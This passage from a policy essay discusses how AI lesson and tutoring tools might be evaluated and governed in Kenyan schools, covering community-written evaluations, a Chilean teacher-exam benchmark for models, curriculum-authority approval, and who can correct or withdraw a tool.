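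Other countries could use the method, however. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* describes interest from Brazil and Uganda, and a small version that Sri Lanka has already run. The organisers also took a sample of the community's judgements back to experts to check that raters had understood the criteria. Karya, the Indian organisation that recruited and paid Samiksha's contributors, mentions in its annual report, *End of The Year 2025* (2025), that partners already use its platform in Kenya.

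Weval, a free platform from the Collective Intelligence Project, takes much less effort to use. A teacher describes a situation and writes criteria for a good answer, and Weval tests the most widely used models against them. The project's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* gives the example of Peter, an imaginary biology teacher in rural Montana whose AI assistant suggests museums hours away and too much memorisation. Peter's criteria would reward interactive lessons. A teacher in Kisumu could write opposite criteria, such as requiring the teacher to work through an example before pupils try one, and Weval would test for those. This flexibility is an advantage over a fixed benchmark, but it also means that a result is only as representative as the person who wrote the criteria.

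Ready-made tests save this work but leave the main choices to someone else. *Introducing IndQA* describes a test for which Indian experts supplied the grading criteria and ideal answers, but OpenAI runs it. Learning Commons (2026) offers American-built software that estimates how difficult a text is for its reader. A passage about Thanksgiving is much easier for a child in Ohio than for one in Kisumu, so a Kenyan school would have to check the scores against its own pupils' understanding.

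### A test from Chilean teacher examinations

Chile's education ministry examines teachers on how to teach, and the results affect their careers. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) turned these examinations into a test for models. One question asks which preschool child shows that she can describe natural objects. The answer is Soledad, who rubs seeds in her hands and says "Prickly", not Maria, who collects leaves in a basket.

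The researchers began with 9,978 multiple-choice questions and kept 920 on general teaching and 223 on special educational needs. On the general questions, 97 models scored from 28% to 89%. The researchers estimate that Chilean teachers would score about 50%, but they based this on results for whole examination papers, and no teacher sits papers in every subject. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model in 2025, but newer models have since replaced it.

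This is one of the few tests of teaching knowledge from outside the richest countries, but it reveals little about Chilean norms because the researchers removed questions that depended on Chilean law or culture to make the test useful elsewhere. They also acknowledge that ideas of good teaching vary between countries. A Chilean ministry choosing a tool might learn more from the questions they removed.

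Another step could have hidden differences in norms. The researchers reviewed the questions that at least 31 of the 36 models got wrong in an early trial, about 10% of the total. They found flaws such as bad grammar or more than one defensible answer, and dropped the questions. Most were probably just bad questions. But if Chilean examiners and the models disagreed about good teaching, the result would look much the same. Nearly every model would choose an answer that the examiners rejected, and an outside reader would find both that answer and the examiners' defensible.

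As Lelièvre and colleagues note, the test also measures a model's knowledge rather than the lessons it writes. A model might correctly choose "demonstrate before independent practice" from four options and still produce the bedroom lesson when a teacher asks for division with money. A Kenyan version could keep the local questions and follow each with a request for a lesson on the same point, to see whether the lesson matches the model's answer.

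### Official approval in Kenya

KICD, the curriculum authority, vets and approves curriculum materials under a 2013 law. A textbook publisher submits a manuscript, evaluators judge it against the curriculum design, and KICD adds successful titles to an official list called the Orange Book. Schools and parents can check the list before buying a textbook.

KICD already has trouble keeping unapproved printed materials out of schools. Kihaki reports in *KICD warns parents against unapproved CBE assessment books* that some sellers lacked professional qualifications and simply copied teachers' materials. Nyaundi reports in *KICD warns schools over unauthorised textbooks* that, after a similar warning to schools, publishers promised to work with the copyright board and the police to pursue offenders.

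Publishers also increasingly meet authors who rely on AI tools, Osano reports in *Publishers sound alarm over AI-generated textbooks*. The approval process can still work, at least in principle, because evaluators read the same pages that pupils will read.

Text that a tool generates on demand is harder to approve. allAfrica's *AI Is Already in Kenya's Classrooms. Is the Education System Ready?* (2026) describes teachers trying AI for lesson plans and quizzes. A plan that a teacher edits is arguably her own work, and teachers have always written lesson plans without sending them to KICD. Evaluators of a chat tutor have no manuscript to read, and even if they approved a hundred sample replies, they couldn't be certain what it would tell a pupil next.

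The Kenya Institute of Curriculum Development (KICD) could approve the AI tool instead of the text of each lesson. The company would submit the system prompt, the model version and any library of local materials, and KICD would audit a random sample of lessons or replies. Approval would apply only to that version, so a changed model would have to pass again before schools received it. KICD should tell parents that this is a weaker promise than approval of a textbook, because it reads the whole textbook but would check only a sample of the tool's output. It could report, for example, that fewer than one reply in 20 in the sample broke the rules.

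A company may update its model several times a year to fix errors, and if each update needs approval, a slow review would keep pupils on the worse version. KICD could allow urgent corrections immediately and audit them afterwards, while requiring changes to how the tutor teaches to wait for review.

### Who can block, correct or withdraw a tool

The Collective Intelligence Project hopes that public evidence from hundreds of tests will persuade companies to improve their models. This may work, especially if customers can switch to a better model. But a school in Kisumu is a tiny customer, and a company can ignore its audit, so the audit will matter only if someone who receives it has the power to act.

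Teachers need to be able to reject or change a lesson without penalty, even when a county official expects them to use the tool. If a chat tutor gives children dangerous or degrading replies, the school needs to be able to turn it off the same afternoon, without waiting for KICD to meet.

The company has to make most corrections, because a school usually can't edit the system prompt. The buyer's contract should set a deadline for fixing faults and let schools return to the previous version if an update makes lessons worse. It should also require the company to show that it has fixed the problem, using a new sample of lessons chosen by someone else.

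The curriculum authority or the ministry should decide whether to withdraw lessons across the country, because it can compare complaints from many schools. It should publish the grounds for withdrawal before the first audit. Otherwise, a ministry that has already paid for a million licences will be tempted to accept whatever failure rate it finds. An independent body should be able to order an audit when parents object to instructions that the ministry itself wrote.

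Parents and pupils need a way to start a review, but not a veto over every lesson. If any family can require the school to examine a lesson and answer in writing, the three Muslim families can have the church problems reviewed without winning a vote.

A school may have the legal power to withdraw a tool but be unable to exercise that power. If the lesson generator supplies every lesson plan and the textbooks have fallen apart, the Kisumu teacher would have nothing to teach from if the school stopped using the generator. A ministry that wants schools to be free to refuse a tool has to keep paying for textbooks.
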